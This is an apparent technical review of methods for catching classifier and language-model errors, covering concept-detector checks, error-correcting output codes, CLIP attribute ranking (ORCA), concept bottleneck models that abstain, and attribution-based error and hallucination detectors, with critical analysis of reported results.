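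Real detectors are imperfect, so the check sometimes departs from this rule. Some departures are noise, but others could be informative. Softmax probabilities have to add up to one even when an image looks like none of the classes, whereas the concept outputs can all be close to zero. On CIFAR-10, the detectors found fewer than six concepts in 0.7% of the test images, although every class should have nine. The network was right on only 32% of those images. Among the other flagged images, it was right on 42% of a sample with six to 12 concepts and 48% of those with more than 12. So the number of concepts found is related to how often the network is wrong, but the check discards that number when it reduces the result to pass or fail. However, the network may also have had low confidence on the images with few concepts, in which case the confidence score would already have caught them.

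The detected concepts also may not explain the prediction at all, because the class layer doesn't use the concept layer's outputs. Finding the cat/dog concept shows that the activations contain enough information to detect it, but not that the network relied on it to choose the label. Nanda and colleagues accept that people may not recognise their concepts, which they treat as a drawback of automation. But a concept that nobody can name and the class layer doesn't use is very different from a reason such as "it has stripes".

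### Error-correcting output codes

The patterns of present and absent concepts closely resemble the codewords in an older technique. In *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Dietterich and Bakiri gave each class a codeword, a string of ones and zeros, and trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each position in the string. One of their codes gives each of the ten digits a codeword with 15 positions. Each of the 15 classifiers gives an answer for a new image, and the system chooses the digit whose codeword differs from those answers in the fewest places. Any two codewords in this code differ in at least seven places, so the system still chooses the right digit if up to three classifiers are wrong.

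The concept patterns can also serve as codewords. In the order cat/dog, cat/zebra, dog/zebra, a cat is 110, a dog is 101 and a zebra is 011, so any two codewords differ in two places. If one detector fails on a cat and the pattern becomes 100, it is equally close to cat and dog, so a system can detect the mistake but not correct it. With ten classes, any two patterns differ in 16 of 45 places, and a system that chose the nearest pattern could correct up to seven wrong detectors.

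Such codes work only if the classifiers tend to err on different inputs, so Dietterich and Bakiri designed codes whose positions were as unlike one another as possible. The concept detectors don't meet this condition. For a cat that the network labels "dog" to pass the check on CIFAR-10, 16 detectors must be wrong at once: eight must miss concepts that cats have and dogs lack, and eight must find concepts that dogs have and cats lack. If the detectors' mistakes were unrelated, this would almost never happen. Yet 6.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images got a wrong label from the network and passed the check, which is more than half of all the network's errors. The most likely reason is that the activations for these images resembled those for the wrong class and misled every detector toward that class.

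Nanda and colleagues acknowledge the similarity but argue that output codes provide no explanation check with a built-in option to reject a prediction. Their claim about rejection is too strong, because Dietterich and Bakiri had already used codewords to decide which cases to reject. They measured confidence as the distance to the second-nearest codeword minus the distance to the nearest, and rejected the cases with the smallest differences. On recordings of spoken letters, this left more than half of the test examples, with no errors among them, although a network with one output per class also achieved this. *Shaping the Error-Reject Curve of Error Correcting Output Coding Systems* later compared rules that reject cases at different levels of such a system.

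The two methods still differ in where the label comes from. An output code has no class layer, so if the classifiers produce a perfect codeword for "dog", the system predicts "dog" with high confidence. In the concept check, the class layer may predict "cat" even though the concepts match "dog", and the check then flags the prediction.

Output codes also suggest what might happen if people chose the concepts for their meaning. Dietterich and Bakiri describe a code for digits in which each position stands for a visible feature, such as a vertical line or a closed curve. The codewords for 4 and 5 differ in one place, because only the 5 has a curve that opens to the left, so a mistake about that curve turns one digit into the other. In tests on the pronunciation of English words, a neural network with a meaningful code got 71.5% of letters right, compared with 74.9% for one with an error-correcting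 code. *Providing Error Detection for Deep Learning Image Classifiers Using Self-Explainability* (2022), which uses named concepts, notes a related limit, that a concept shared by the true and predicted classes cannot expose the error.

### Deliberately altered images

The check did have a clear advantage over confidence on images altered to fool the network. Small changes, often too small for people to see, can make a network choose the wrong label. Nanda and colleagues took images that their networks had labelled correctly, altered them in four standard ways until the labels changed, and counted how many the check flagged.

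On CIFAR-10, the check flagged at least 98% of the images altered in three of the four ways, but only 41% of those altered in the fourth. On Fashion-MNIST, it flagged at least 99% of the images altered in each of the four ways, but also about a quarter of the correct predictions on ordinary images. On CIFAR-100, it flagged only 45% to 50% of the altered images.

They then measured how much an image had to change before it got a wrong label and also passed the check. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between the original and the altered image was 0.31 for changing the label alone, 0.35 for getting past the confidence threshold, and 5.31 for passing the check. On Fashion-MNIST the averages were 0.26, 0.49 and 3.16. The confidence threshold therefore made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. People spotted the alteration in 85% of the images changed to pass the check, but did no better than guessing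 on images altered only to change the label.

The amount of change needed varied widely between images. For the check on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was 5.62, larger than the average. The figures also depend on the procedure that altered the images, and a better one might have succeeded with smaller changes.

The advantage arises even though both layers take the same activations as input. Someone who sets out to change the label needs to move the activations only far enough for the class layer to switch, and many of the 45 concept detectors will still give their original answers. An ordinary mistake isn't aimed at the class layer, so the activations may lie well inside the region for the wrong class, where both layers give the same wrong answer. Good results on altered images are therefore weak evidence that a check will find ordinary mistakes.

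### Images that people find hard

Images that failed the check were also harder for people. Nanda and colleagues recruited 150 people online to classify 344 images from the CIFAR-10 test set. The participants saw each image for one second and then had unlimited time to choose one of the ten classes. Their accuracy, weighted to represent the whole test set, was 91.3% on images that passed the check and 83.2% on images that failed. They also agreed with one another more often on the images that passed.

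Some failures seem to come from images that are themselves unclear. When at most half of the participants agreed on the class of a flagged image, the detectors had usually found fewer than six concepts. A team could use this to find pictures that are blurred, ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

However, the survey doesn't show that the check is especially good at finding hard images. People were right on 83.7% of the images that the network got wrong but the check passed, about the same as on the flagged images. The check therefore missed a large group of equally hard images. The images that passed were easier on average because the network had labelled most of them correctly, and people were right on 91.8% of those. Low confidence might identify hard images just as well, but the survey didn't compare the two.

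### What followed

Nanda and colleagues proposed several improvements, including using more than one set of concepts per class, since photographs of the same kind of animal can look very different. Little seems to have come of these proposals, and no one else appears to have tested the method. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey of research on how well AI systems withstand changed or hostile inputs, describes the method in a sentence but doesn't evaluate it.

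Nanda's later *Foundations of Trustworthy Deep Learning* (2024) gives another reason to doubt that more detectors on the same layer would help much. It reports that a small, randomly chosen subset of a trained network's neurons can work very well on new tasks. If many neurons carry the same information, extra detectors may mostly detect what the existing ones already do. A detector trained on other labels, such as people's notes on which animals have stripes, could add information that the class labels leave out.

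## Checking for named visual attributes

Nanda and colleagues' detectors were built to detect features that cats and dogs share, but nobody could name the features they found. A vision-language model can detect a property described in words, such as "humps on back", without any labelled pictures of humps.

### Scoring an image against a phrase

CLIP, the usual choice, consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. They learned from 400 million images with captions to produce similar lists for an image and its own caption. The similarity between an image and a text is the cosine of the angle between their lists *a* and *b*, multiplied by 100:

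s = 100 × (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

To label a photograph, CLIP computes this score for each class name, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the only classes are "camel", which scores 28, and "horse", which scores 26, CLIP labels the photograph "camel" with a probability of 88%.

Since the text can be any phrase, a class can have several descriptions. In 2023 Menon and Vondrick asked a language model to describe each class and averaged CLIP's scores for the descriptions. *LLMs as Visual Explainers* (2023) gives the example of a hen, with the descriptions "two legs", "red, brown, or white feathers" and "a small body". The class with the highest average becomes the label, and the softmax of the averages gives a confidence score. Nguyen and colleagues call this method DescCLIP and use it as a baseline.

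### Ranking the attributes

Their own method, ORCA, uses the order of the attributes instead of the average. Each class has *K* attributes. ORCA sorts the attributes of all the classes by their similarity to the image and keeps the top *K*. If the image clearly shows a camel, the camel's attributes should fill all *K* places. A mix of attributes from several classes suggests a mistake.

The simpler variant counts. The label is the class with the most attributes in the top *K*, and the confidence score is that class's share of the *K* places. The other variant gives higher places more weight. The weight of place *i* is

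w(i) = log(K + 2 − i) / Σ log(K + 2 − j), where the sum runs over all places *j* from 1 to *K*.

The weights add up to one, and a class's score is the sum of the weights of the places it holds. In an invented example with *K* = 5 and two classes, these are the five highest-scoring phrases out of ten:

| Place | Phrase | Class | Similarity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | humps on back | camel | 29 | 0.272 |
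| 2 | shaggy coat | camel | 28 | 0.245 |
| 3 | flowing mane | horse | 27 | 0.211 |
| 4 | long curved neck | camel | 26 | 0.167 |
| 5 | long legs | horse | 25 | 0.105 |

The camel holds three of the five places, so the counting variant gives a confidence of 0.6. The weighted variant gives 0.272 + 0.245 + 0.167 = 0.68.

If horse phrases take the first two places and camel phrases take the other three, the counting variant still predicts "camel" with a confidence of 0.6. But the weights of the camel phrases now add up to only 0.48 and those of the horse phrases to 0.52, so the weighted variant predicts "horse".

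Unlike Nanda and colleagues' check, ORCA determines the label from its attributes, so it works more like a confidence score computed from those attributes than like a test of an answer produced separately.

For collections with few classes, Nguyen and colleagues got the attributes by asking the language model GPT-3.5 for distinctive features of each class and picking the ten best by hand. For larger collections, they started from a published list with up to 500 candidates per class and kept those most similar on average to the images of that class. This step needs images sorted by class, so ORCA does use some labelled data.

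### Results against confidence and averaged attributes

Nguyen and colleagues tested ORCA on five datasets, including RESISC45, which has satellite images of 45 kinds of scene. The table gives the failure AUROC, then the FPR95, for the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP. The "Plain CLIP" score is the highest softmax probability over the class names.

| Images | Plain CLIP | DescCLIP | ORCA, counting | ORCA, weighted |
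|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.889 / 58.7% | 0.893 / 58.8% | 0.873 / 50.5% | 0.890 / 52.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.812 / 71.1% | 0.825 / 67.4% | 0.834 / 67.4% | 0.834 / 67.0% |
| ImageNet | 0.794 / 72.9% | 0.808 / 71.3% | 0.808 / 69.2% | 0.809 / 71.7% |
| EuroSAT | 0.764 / 80.2% | 0.739 / 77.5% | 0.762 / 77.8% | 0.776 / 71.3% |
| RESISC45 | 0.779 / 80.4% | 0.775 / 82.3% | 0.777 / 86.3% | 0.782 / 76.5% |

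Averaged over the five collections, the weighted variant of ORCA has a failure AUROC only about one point higher than plain CLIP or DescCLIP. On CIFAR-10, DescCLIP ranks errors slightly better than either variant of ORCA. The weighted variant improves FPR95 more, lowering it by an average of 4.8 points compared with plain CLIP and 3.6 points compared with DescCLIP.

The paper's abstract reports that ORCA cuts the FPR95 by 3.7 points on ImageNet and 9 points on EuroSAT, but the two figures come from different variants. The counting variant did best on ImageNet, where the weighted one was slightly worse than DescCLIP. The reverse was true on EuroSAT. On RESISC45 the counting variant accepted 86.3% of the errors, six points more than plain CLIP. A user has to choose a variant before seeing such results, and the weighted one is safer. The counting variant can give only ten different scores when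 *K* is 10, so many predictions tie, which may explain its erratic FPR95.

Nguyen and colleagues also write that the weighted variant beats every baseline on every measure for the satellite images, but their own figures contradict this. On RESISC45, averaging CLIP's scores over several wordings of the class name, such as "a photo of a...", gave a failure AUROC of 0.784, against 0.782 for ORCA. With ResNet-101, another version of CLIP, DescCLIP had a slightly lower FPR95 than weighted ORCA on both satellite collections. Across all five collections, ORCA's average lead over DescCLIP in FPR95 fell to 0.6 points with that version.

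The methods choose different labels, so their scores are tested on different sets of errors. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, plain CLIP labels 58.4% correctly and ORCA's counting variant 63.0%, which leaves about 20,800 errors for plain CLIP and 18,500 for ORCA. With the threshold set to accept 95% of correct predictions, plain CLIP also accepts about 15,200 errors and ORCA about 12,800. If ORCA had accepted the same share of its errors as plain CLIP, it would have accepted 13,500. So about 1,700 of the 2,400 errors avoided come from better labels and only 700 from a better score. DescCLIP, which has nearly the same accuracy as ORCA, accepts about 13,100 errors.

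A direct test would keep CLIP's ordinary labels and count how many of the top *K* attributes belong to each label. The labels and attributes could then disagree, and both scores would be tested on the same errors. Nguyen and colleagues didn't report this test. Their two further experiments varied the number of attributes and the weighting formula. More attributes helped on CIFAR-100, where they tried 5 to 20. The logarithmic weights did best on EuroSAT, where the weighted variant also had its largest gain. If they chose the formula because of that result, the gain is probably somewhat overstated.

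### Whether CLIP finds the attribute

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the method with a picture of a ship that CLIP labelled "automobile" because the picture also showed a road. ORCA gave the label low confidence because the top attributes were split between two classes, with "four wheels" for automobiles and "cargo area" for trucks among them. Both classes were wrong, and the confidence might have stayed high if trucks hadn't been one of the options. The ship also had no wheels, so it is unclear what the score for "four wheels" measures.

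In *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) tested whether CLIP's score for a part depends on the part being in the picture. For each part, they compared images that show it, images that don't show it but belong to a class that normally has it, and images of a class that never has it. They used images from ImageNet, CUB (photographs of 200 bird species) and a collection of monument photographs.

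| Images | Part visible | Part not visible, same class | Different class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 |
| Monuments | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 |

The average score depended heavily on the class and hardly at all on whether the part was present. Images without the part scored higher than images with it in 40% to 50% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The test covered parts such as beaks and arches, so CLIP may do better with colours or textures.

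A score that follows the class can help avoid false alarms when an attribute is hidden. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) notes that an attribute typical of a class may be invisible in a particular image because of pose, viewpoint or an obstruction. In a close-up of a camel's face, a perfect hump detector would find nothing and could raise a false alarm, while CLIP would probably still give "humps on back" a high score. However, such a score is weak evidence against a wrong label. If a horse looks enough like a camel for CLIP to label it one, the same resemblance is likely to raise the scores of the camel's attributes, so the attribute check largely repeats the comparison with the class name.

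The wording of the descriptions may also matter less than it seems. *Waffling around for Performance* (2023) replaced the language model's descriptions with random words and characters. Accuracy on EuroSAT was 44.3% with the random text and 43.3% with the real descriptions, and on a collection of food photographs it was 83.3% and 82.8%. The real descriptions changed more of CLIP's labels, and using both kinds of text raised accuracy further, so the meaning of the descriptions had some effect. But better accuracy with attributes does not by itself show that CLIP found them. Running ORCA with random phrases assigned to each class would show how much of its gain depends on what the phrases mean.

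### A detector trained on labelled errors

ViLU, Lafon and colleagues' error detector for CLIP, gives an idea of how much room for improvement there is. It trains a small network on labelled images to estimate, from CLIP's embeddings of the image and the candidate labels, the probability that CLIP's chosen label is wrong. It uses no named attributes and leaves CLIP's labels unchanged.

On ImageNet, with the same version of CLIP, ViLU's FPR95 was 47.4%, against 71.3% for CLIP's confidence. ORCA's best FPR95 was 69.2%, against a similar baseline of 72.9%. On CIFAR-10, ViLU cut the FPR95 from 52.1% to 7.7%. CLIP's numbers therefore contain much more information about its errors than ORCA's ranking extracts, but extracting it takes labelled examples. ViLU needed about 32,000 images, or 2.5% of the ImageNet training data, to outperform confidence, and it lost most of its advantage when it had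 no labels from the collection it was tested on. ORCA doesn't need labels showing which of CLIP's answers were wrong. Neither paper tests whether attribute scores would improve a trained detector like ViLU.

The baseline also varies widely between the two papers. On EuroSAT, Lafon and colleagues measured a failure AUROC of 0.641 for CLIP's confidence, while Nguyen and colleagues measured 0.764. That 12-point gap is about ten times weighted ORCA's gain over plain CLIP on EuroSAT. CLIP's accuracy differed too, at 35.8% and 41.1%. Different test images or wordings of the class names could account for both differences.

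### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model goes further than ORCA by building named attributes into the network. As Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, one part of the model predicts a list of concepts from the image, and a second part predicts the label from that list alone, without using the image. A bird classifier might first estimate the wing colour and beak shape, then use them to predict the species.

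The values may still not mean what their names suggest. When both parts learn together, the first can encode other clues about the label in the concept values. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this by training several models separately and swapping their parts. If "red wings" means the same thing in every model, the swap should have little effect on accuracy. On CUB, with full concept labels, it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On artificial pictures of coloured shapes, when training gave less weight to the concept labels, the original models stayed almost perfectly accurate, but the swapped ones fell to chance. Agreement between the concept values and the true concepts also fell to chance, so checking such a model's label against its concept values would not show whether the label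 fits the named attributes.

Concept labels can also add less outside information than they seem to. The *Auditing* paper describes the widely used processed version of CUB, which gives every bird of a species the same attributes, based on what most birds of that species have. Like Nanda and colleagues' concepts, these labels follow entirely from the class, so people's observations add only which species share an attribute.

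### Bottleneck models that decline to answer

Joren, Marx and Ustun (2024), in *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards*, let a bottleneck model withhold its answer when its concepts are uncertain. Suppose a model for skin images estimates a 90% chance of irregular streaks and a 60% chance of a blue-white veil. Suppose also that its second part gives these probabilities of melanoma:

| Streaks | Veil | Chance of this combination | Probability of melanoma |
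|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 54% | 95% |
| yes | no | 36% | 60% |
| no | yes | 6% | 70% |
| no | no | 4% | 10% |

If the model treats both concepts as present, it predicts "melanoma" with 95% confidence. Joren and colleagues instead average over the combinations, which gives 77.5%. This is below a threshold of 90%, so the model makes no prediction. A doctor can then check whether the veil is there, and the model recalculates.

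They compared this with a classifier that uses no concepts. The table shows coverage at a 90% confidence threshold. For the last column, they replaced some of the estimated concepts with their true values, as if an expert had confirmed them.

| Task | No concepts | Safeguard | Safeguard with confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warblers | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Flycatchers | 83% | 37% | 100% |
| Melanoma | 0% | 14% | 73% |
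| Skin cancer | 0% | 37% | 39% |

Without confirmation, the safeguard answered more often than the ordinary classifier on the two medical tasks and less often on the two bird tasks. These figures don't measure whether the answers were correct, so an overconfident model would look better than a cautious one. The test sets were small. Judging by the percentages, the melanoma set had only about 70 images. The most consistent gains came from confirmation, which adds information that neither the concepts nor the confidence score contained.

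Feng and colleagues use disagreement between models instead. They trained ten bottleneck models to be about equally accurate while relying on different concepts. When the models' labels for an image differ too much, an expert checks one concept, and the models that had it right get more weight. This repeats until the models agree or the questions run out. On one type of skin lesion and on pictures of beavers, this method answered more cases, more accurately and with fewer questions, than a safeguard built on a single model. The comparison didn't include the confidence of an ordinary classifier, so it doesn't show whether the method works better than using that confidence.

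*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) compares concept disagreement with confidence, using text. Its model has five sets of concept detectors and measures how much the sets disagree about concepts such as the quality of the food in a restaurant review. The rank correlation between disagreement and errors on those reviews was 0.287, compared with 0.098 for a temperature-scaled model and 0.201 for an ensemble of five ordinary networks. At the models' accuracies of about 71%, and ignoring ties, these correlations correspond to failure AUROCs of about 0.68, 0.56 and 0.63.

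This is some of the most direct evidence for concepts, but 0.56 is unusually poor for a confidence score. The models had different accuracies and made different errors, and nobody tested what disagreement added beyond confidence. Mukherjee and colleagues themselves call the correlation moderate.

They also trained their model to predict when human readers would disagree about a concept, but these predictions were a poor warning of errors. Among reviews on which the detectors agreed, the model was right 85.7% of the time when it predicted disagreement between readers and 78.8% when it didn't. Sending the ambiguous reviews to a person might be useful for other reasons, but the model was right more often on those reviews than on the rest.

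*Conceptualizing Uncertainty* (2025) compares concepts directly with uncertainty scores, but for detecting images unlike the training data rather than ordinary mistakes on familiar classes. Its method looks for concepts that tend to appear when an image classifier is uncertain, and rejects images with those concepts first. Past a certain number of rejections, this caught a larger share of the unfamiliar images than uncertainty scores alone did.

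Ordinary mistakes are hard to catch by checking concepts, partly because correct answers often come with wrong concepts. In *ReCAP*, Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues (2026) studied medical models that query one concept at a time until they can make a diagnosis. With the strongest earlier method, an average of 27.1% of correct diagnoses across five image collections used at least one wrongly predicted concept. A check that caught every wrong concept would therefore flag more than a quarter of the correct diagnoses.

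Their own method cut this to 9.6%, partly by letting the concept detector give no answer when its confidence was low. The method also used fewer than half as many concepts, which left fewer chances for a mistake. If each concept had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, 40% of explanations with ten concepts would contain a mistake, compared with 23% of those with five.

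## Learning from feature attributions which answers are wrong

The concept checks require a list of expected reasons. Another approach is to collect some of the network's right and wrong answers, explain each one, and train a second model to tell them apart by their explanations. Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, did this with feature attributions. They also trained a control model with the same information about the words in each question but no attributions, so comparing the two models shows how much the attributions contributed.

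They used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that is very small by current standards. They trained it on SQuAD, a collection of questions whose answers appear word for word in a Wikipedia passage. On new SQuAD questions, the model's average F1 was 92.2. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer, and 100 is a perfect match. They then tested the model on three other collections. SQuAD-Adversarial adds a misleading sentence to the end of each passage, TriviaQA uses text from the web, and many HotpotQA questions take several steps of reasoning. The average F1 fell to 68.0 on SQuAD-Adversarial, 62.1 on TriviaQA and 66.3 on HotpotQA.

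### From word scores to a warning

LIME or SHAP first gives each word an attribution by masking words at random. The method then adds up the attributions of all words of the same kind. For a property *v*, such as "proper noun in the question", the sum is

F(v) = Σ φᵢ, over all words *i* that have property *v*,

where φᵢ is the attribution of word *i*.

Suppose a passage explains that Marie Curie studied physics in Paris, and someone has added "Albert Einstein studied physics in Zurich" at the end. The question is "Where did Marie Curie study physics?" The table gives invented attributions for one model that answers "Paris" and another that answers "Zurich".

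| Word in the question | Type | Model answers "Paris" | Model answers "Zurich" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | question word | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| did | verb | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Marie | proper noun | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Curie | proper noun | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| study | verb | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| physics | noun | 0.06 | 0.22 |

The attributions to proper nouns in the question sum to 0.40 for the right answer and 0.05 for the wrong one. The second model found a sentence about studying physics, but the name in the question had almost no effect on its answer. The sums for the whole question, 0.65 and 0.60, are too close to show this clearly.

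Ye and Durrett calculated a sum for each of 25 word types in each of three parts of the input (the question, the passage and the answer), plus a total for each part, making 78 sums. They passed these to a random forest, a set of a few hundred decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the sum for proper nouns in the question is above 0.2, and the forest combines the trees' outputs into one score. They trained the forest on 500 questions from the new collection, each labelled by whether RoBERTa had answered it correctly. They then used the forest's score in place of RoBERTa's confidence score.

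The forest had no built-in preference for names, but on SQuAD-Adversarial it relied most on the attributions to proper nouns in the question, probably because the added sentences usually contain the wrong name. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, it relied most on the probability RoBERTa assigned to its answer.

### What the attributions added

The forest also received information unrelated to the explanations: the probabilities of RoBERTa's five best answers, the lengths of the passage and the answer, and the types of words in the input. Any of these might identify hard questions. The sums also depend partly on word counts, since a question with five names will tend to have a larger sum for proper nouns than a question with one. The control forest therefore had all 85 of these features but none of the 78 sums of attributions.

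For the three question-answering collections, Ye and Durrett measured the area under the coverage-F1 curve. It resembles the area under the risk-coverage curve, but averages F1 instead of error rates, so higher is better. On SQuAD-Adversarial, ranking the answers randomly would score about 68, the model's average F1, and ranking them perfectly would score at most about 94.

They also tested a RoBERTa model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They applied it to deciding whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) and whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC). For both tasks, the table gives an ordinary AUC, where 50 is chance.

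| Data | Confidence | Control | With LIME | Gain of control over confidence | Further gain with LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-Adversarial | 70.9 | 77.4 | 83.9 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| TriviaQA | 76.7 | 77.6 | 78.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| HotpotQA | 75.7 | 76.6 | 78.2 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| QNLI | 41.2 | 82.0 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 0.6 |
| MRPC | 50.0 | 79.3 | 81.0 | 29.3 | 1.7 |

The attributions improved on the control on every collection, but by less than two points outside SQuAD-Adversarial. These small gains were fairly consistent, with a standard deviation between 0.2 and 0.9 points across 20 random choices of training questions. SHAP did slightly worse than LIME on all five collections and added nothing on QNLI. Ye and Durrett suspect this is because SHAP gives a lot of weight to inputs with nearly every word masked, which hardly make sense as text.

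The large gains on QNLI and MRPC have little to do with explanations. Both tasks have only two possible answers, so a forest that predicts "wrong" when the model answers "yes" is in effect answering "no". The original model was right on only 50.5% of QNLI, about as often as a coin toss, and the forest learned much of the task itself from its 500 examples. If the full method were compared only with confidence, the attributions would seem to add 41 points on QNLI, when they actually add less than one.

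The gain on SQuAD-Adversarial is large enough to matter in practice. If the system answers only the highest-scoring half of the questions, its average F1 is 72.1 with confidence, 76.1 with the control and 84.2 with LIME. On TriviaQA, the corresponding figures are 76.3, 79.1 and 79.6.

Attributions also helped when there were few labels. With 100 training questions instead of 500, the control did worse than plain confidence on both TriviaQA and HotpotQA, while the forest with LIME still did slightly better than plain confidence, by 0.5 and 0.8 points.

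### Distractor sentences and transfer

SQuAD-Adversarial is an unusually favourable test for this method. The errors on it share a cause that affects which words in the question influence the answer. Ranking answers by confidence also works unusually poorly there, scoring 70.9 against about 68 for a random order.

The forest trained on SQuAD-Adversarial did not transfer to ordinary questions. It scored 72.9 on TriviaQA and 71.4 on HotpotQA, about four points below plain confidence on each. Forests trained on TriviaQA or HotpotQA also did worse than confidence on SQuAD-Adversarial. Forests transferred better between TriviaQA and HotpotQA, beating confidence by 1.3 points in one direction and 1.2 in the other. But a forest that used only the answer probabilities and the two lengths came within 0.3 and 0.9 points of those results.

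Another experiment was more encouraging. Ye and Durrett trained forests on 1,000 ordinary SQuAD questions mixed with 1,000 from TriviaQA or HotpotQA, then tested them on an equal mixture of SQuAD and SQuAD-Adversarial. Confidence scored 85.0, the controls scored 85.3 and 85.1, and the forests with LIME scored 90.9 and 91.7, although their training data contained no distractor sentences. The forests may have learned from the ordinary SQuAD questions what attributions look like when RoBERTa works well. If so, they were doing something close to checking whether an explanation is typical of correct answers.

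### Other uses for 500 labelled questions

Anyone with 500 labelled questions and access to the model's parameters could instead fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on those questions. Ye and Durrett tried this and ranked the new answers by the model's confidence alone. This scored 92.7 on SQuAD-Adversarial, compared with 83.9 for the forest with LIME. Fine-tuning also scored higher on HotpotQA (82.5 against 78.2), but slightly lower on TriviaQA (77.6 against 78.7).

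Much of this advantage comes from better answers rather than better error detection, though users benefit either way. Fine-tuning raised the average F1 on SQuAD-Adversarial from 68.0 to 84.3, so even ranking the new answers at random would have scored about 84.

Many companies offer their models only as a service, and their customers may be unable to fine-tune them. But the explanations are expensive for customers who pay for each call. LIME needed 2,048 calls to the model for each question, so explaining the 500 training questions took about a million calls, and each new question needs another 2,048. Ye and Durrett accept that this limits the method, and suggest it for users who pay for access rather than for each call.

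### Better models and smaller gains

Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023), in *CATfOOD*, repeated the experiment with SHAP on six collections. They also had larger language models write altered versions of the SQuAD questions, retrained RoBERTa with them, and tested whether the forest still helped. The table gives the AUC with confidence alone and with SHAP. The retrained model in the table learned from questions written by Flan-UL2, one of those language models.

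| Data | Original: confidence | Original: SHAP | Retrained: confidence | Retrained: SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-Adversarial | 68.5 | 84.3 | 74.9 | 85.4 |
| TriviaQA | 58.3 | 71.8 | 73.2 | 75.3 |
| HotpotQA | 74.0 | 75.5 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Natural Questions | 70.1 | 77.9 | 80.0 | 81.4 |
| NewsQA | 71.3 | 75.2 | 76.7 | 77.4 |
| BioASQ | 72.1 | 76.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 |

The large gain on SQuAD-Adversarial appeared again, and most of it remained after retraining. On the other five collections, the average gain fell from 6.3 points to 1.5. With questions written by another language model, GPT-NeoXT, it fell to 0.3. The retrained model's plain confidence averaged 77.7 on those five collections, compared with 75.4 for the original model with SHAP. As with fine-tuning, part of that improvement came from more accurate answers.

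Even the gains for the original model probably overstate what the explanations added, because Sachdeva and colleagues did not include a control without attributions. Ye and Durrett's control accounted for half of the improvement on SQuAD-Adversarial. On TriviaQA, confidence scored 58.3 in one study and 76.7 in the other, so the 13.5-point gain there may be due in large part to a weak baseline.

Sachdeva and colleagues also tried four kinds of attribution that take less computation than SHAP. These use the model's internal attention weights or gradients (how strongly the output responds to small changes in each word's representation). With the original model, they did about as well as SHAP on the five ordinary collections. On SQuAD-Adversarial they scored about 78, below SHAP's 84.3 and barely above the 77.4 that Ye and Durrett's control reached without any attributions.

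Li, Hu and Chen (2022), in *Calibration Meets Explanation*, used attributions while training a model instead of checking its answers afterwards. Their method penalises the model when a wrongly classified training example has larger attributions, weighted by confidence, than a correctly classified one. This adds no computation when the model is in use. On a collection of sentence pairs unlike the training data, it cut the expected calibration error of the language model BERT from 7.1% to 2.7%. Li and colleagues did not measure how well the model's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, and they left out a comparison with Ye and Durrett's method because of the computation it requires.

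### Larger language models

Later studies have moved from RoBERTa to models that write their own answers, with mixed results. Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2023), in *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, tested six models with between 6.7 and 40 billion parameters on trivia and on questions about capitals, company founders and birthplaces. Attributions were slightly more spread out across the question for wrong answers on the trivia set, but more concentrated on average for wrong answers on the other three sets. The researchers had expected attributions to be concentrated on a few words of the question when the model answered correctly and more spread out when it did not.

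They then trained separate error detectors on attributions, output probabilities and internal activations. Averaged over the 24 combinations of model and question set, the AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.48 for attributions, 0.65 for probabilities and about 0.72 for activations from the last layer. A detector that used all the signals was no better than those that used only one.

Two aspects of this experiment may have put attributions at a disadvantage. Snyder and colleagues explained only the first token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) of each answer, and 96% of the answers began with a line break, so most of the attributions explained why the model had started a new line. The models were also given no passage, so they had to rely on facts learned in training, and attributions to the words of the question may show little about whether a model recalled those facts correctly.

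Attributions could be more useful when a system answers from documents it has retrieved. In *LRP4RAG*, Hu, He and colleagues (2024) traced each answer back to the words of the supplied document and found weaker links when the answer contained hallucinations, meaning claims that contradicted the document or went beyond it. They trained four kinds of classifier to detect hallucinations from these attributions. On 989 answers by a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the classifiers were right 59% to 69% of the time, compared with 52% for flagging every answer. For a 13-billion-parameter model, they were right 64% to 70% of the time, compared with 60% for accepting every answer.

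It is unclear whether these classifiers identify wrong answers better than confidence does. On these answers, Hu and colleagues report no accuracy for perplexity, a standard confidence measure based on the probabilities of the words in an answer. They report two other figures for perplexity, but each is the same for both models, which looks like a copying mistake.

*TPA* (2025) also looks for hallucinations in answers based on retrieved documents, and its features resemble Ye and Durrett's. It divides the probability of each word in the answer among seven sources, including the retrieved text, and averages each source's share separately for nouns, verbs and other word types. Averages have an advantage over sums because they don't grow with the number of words.

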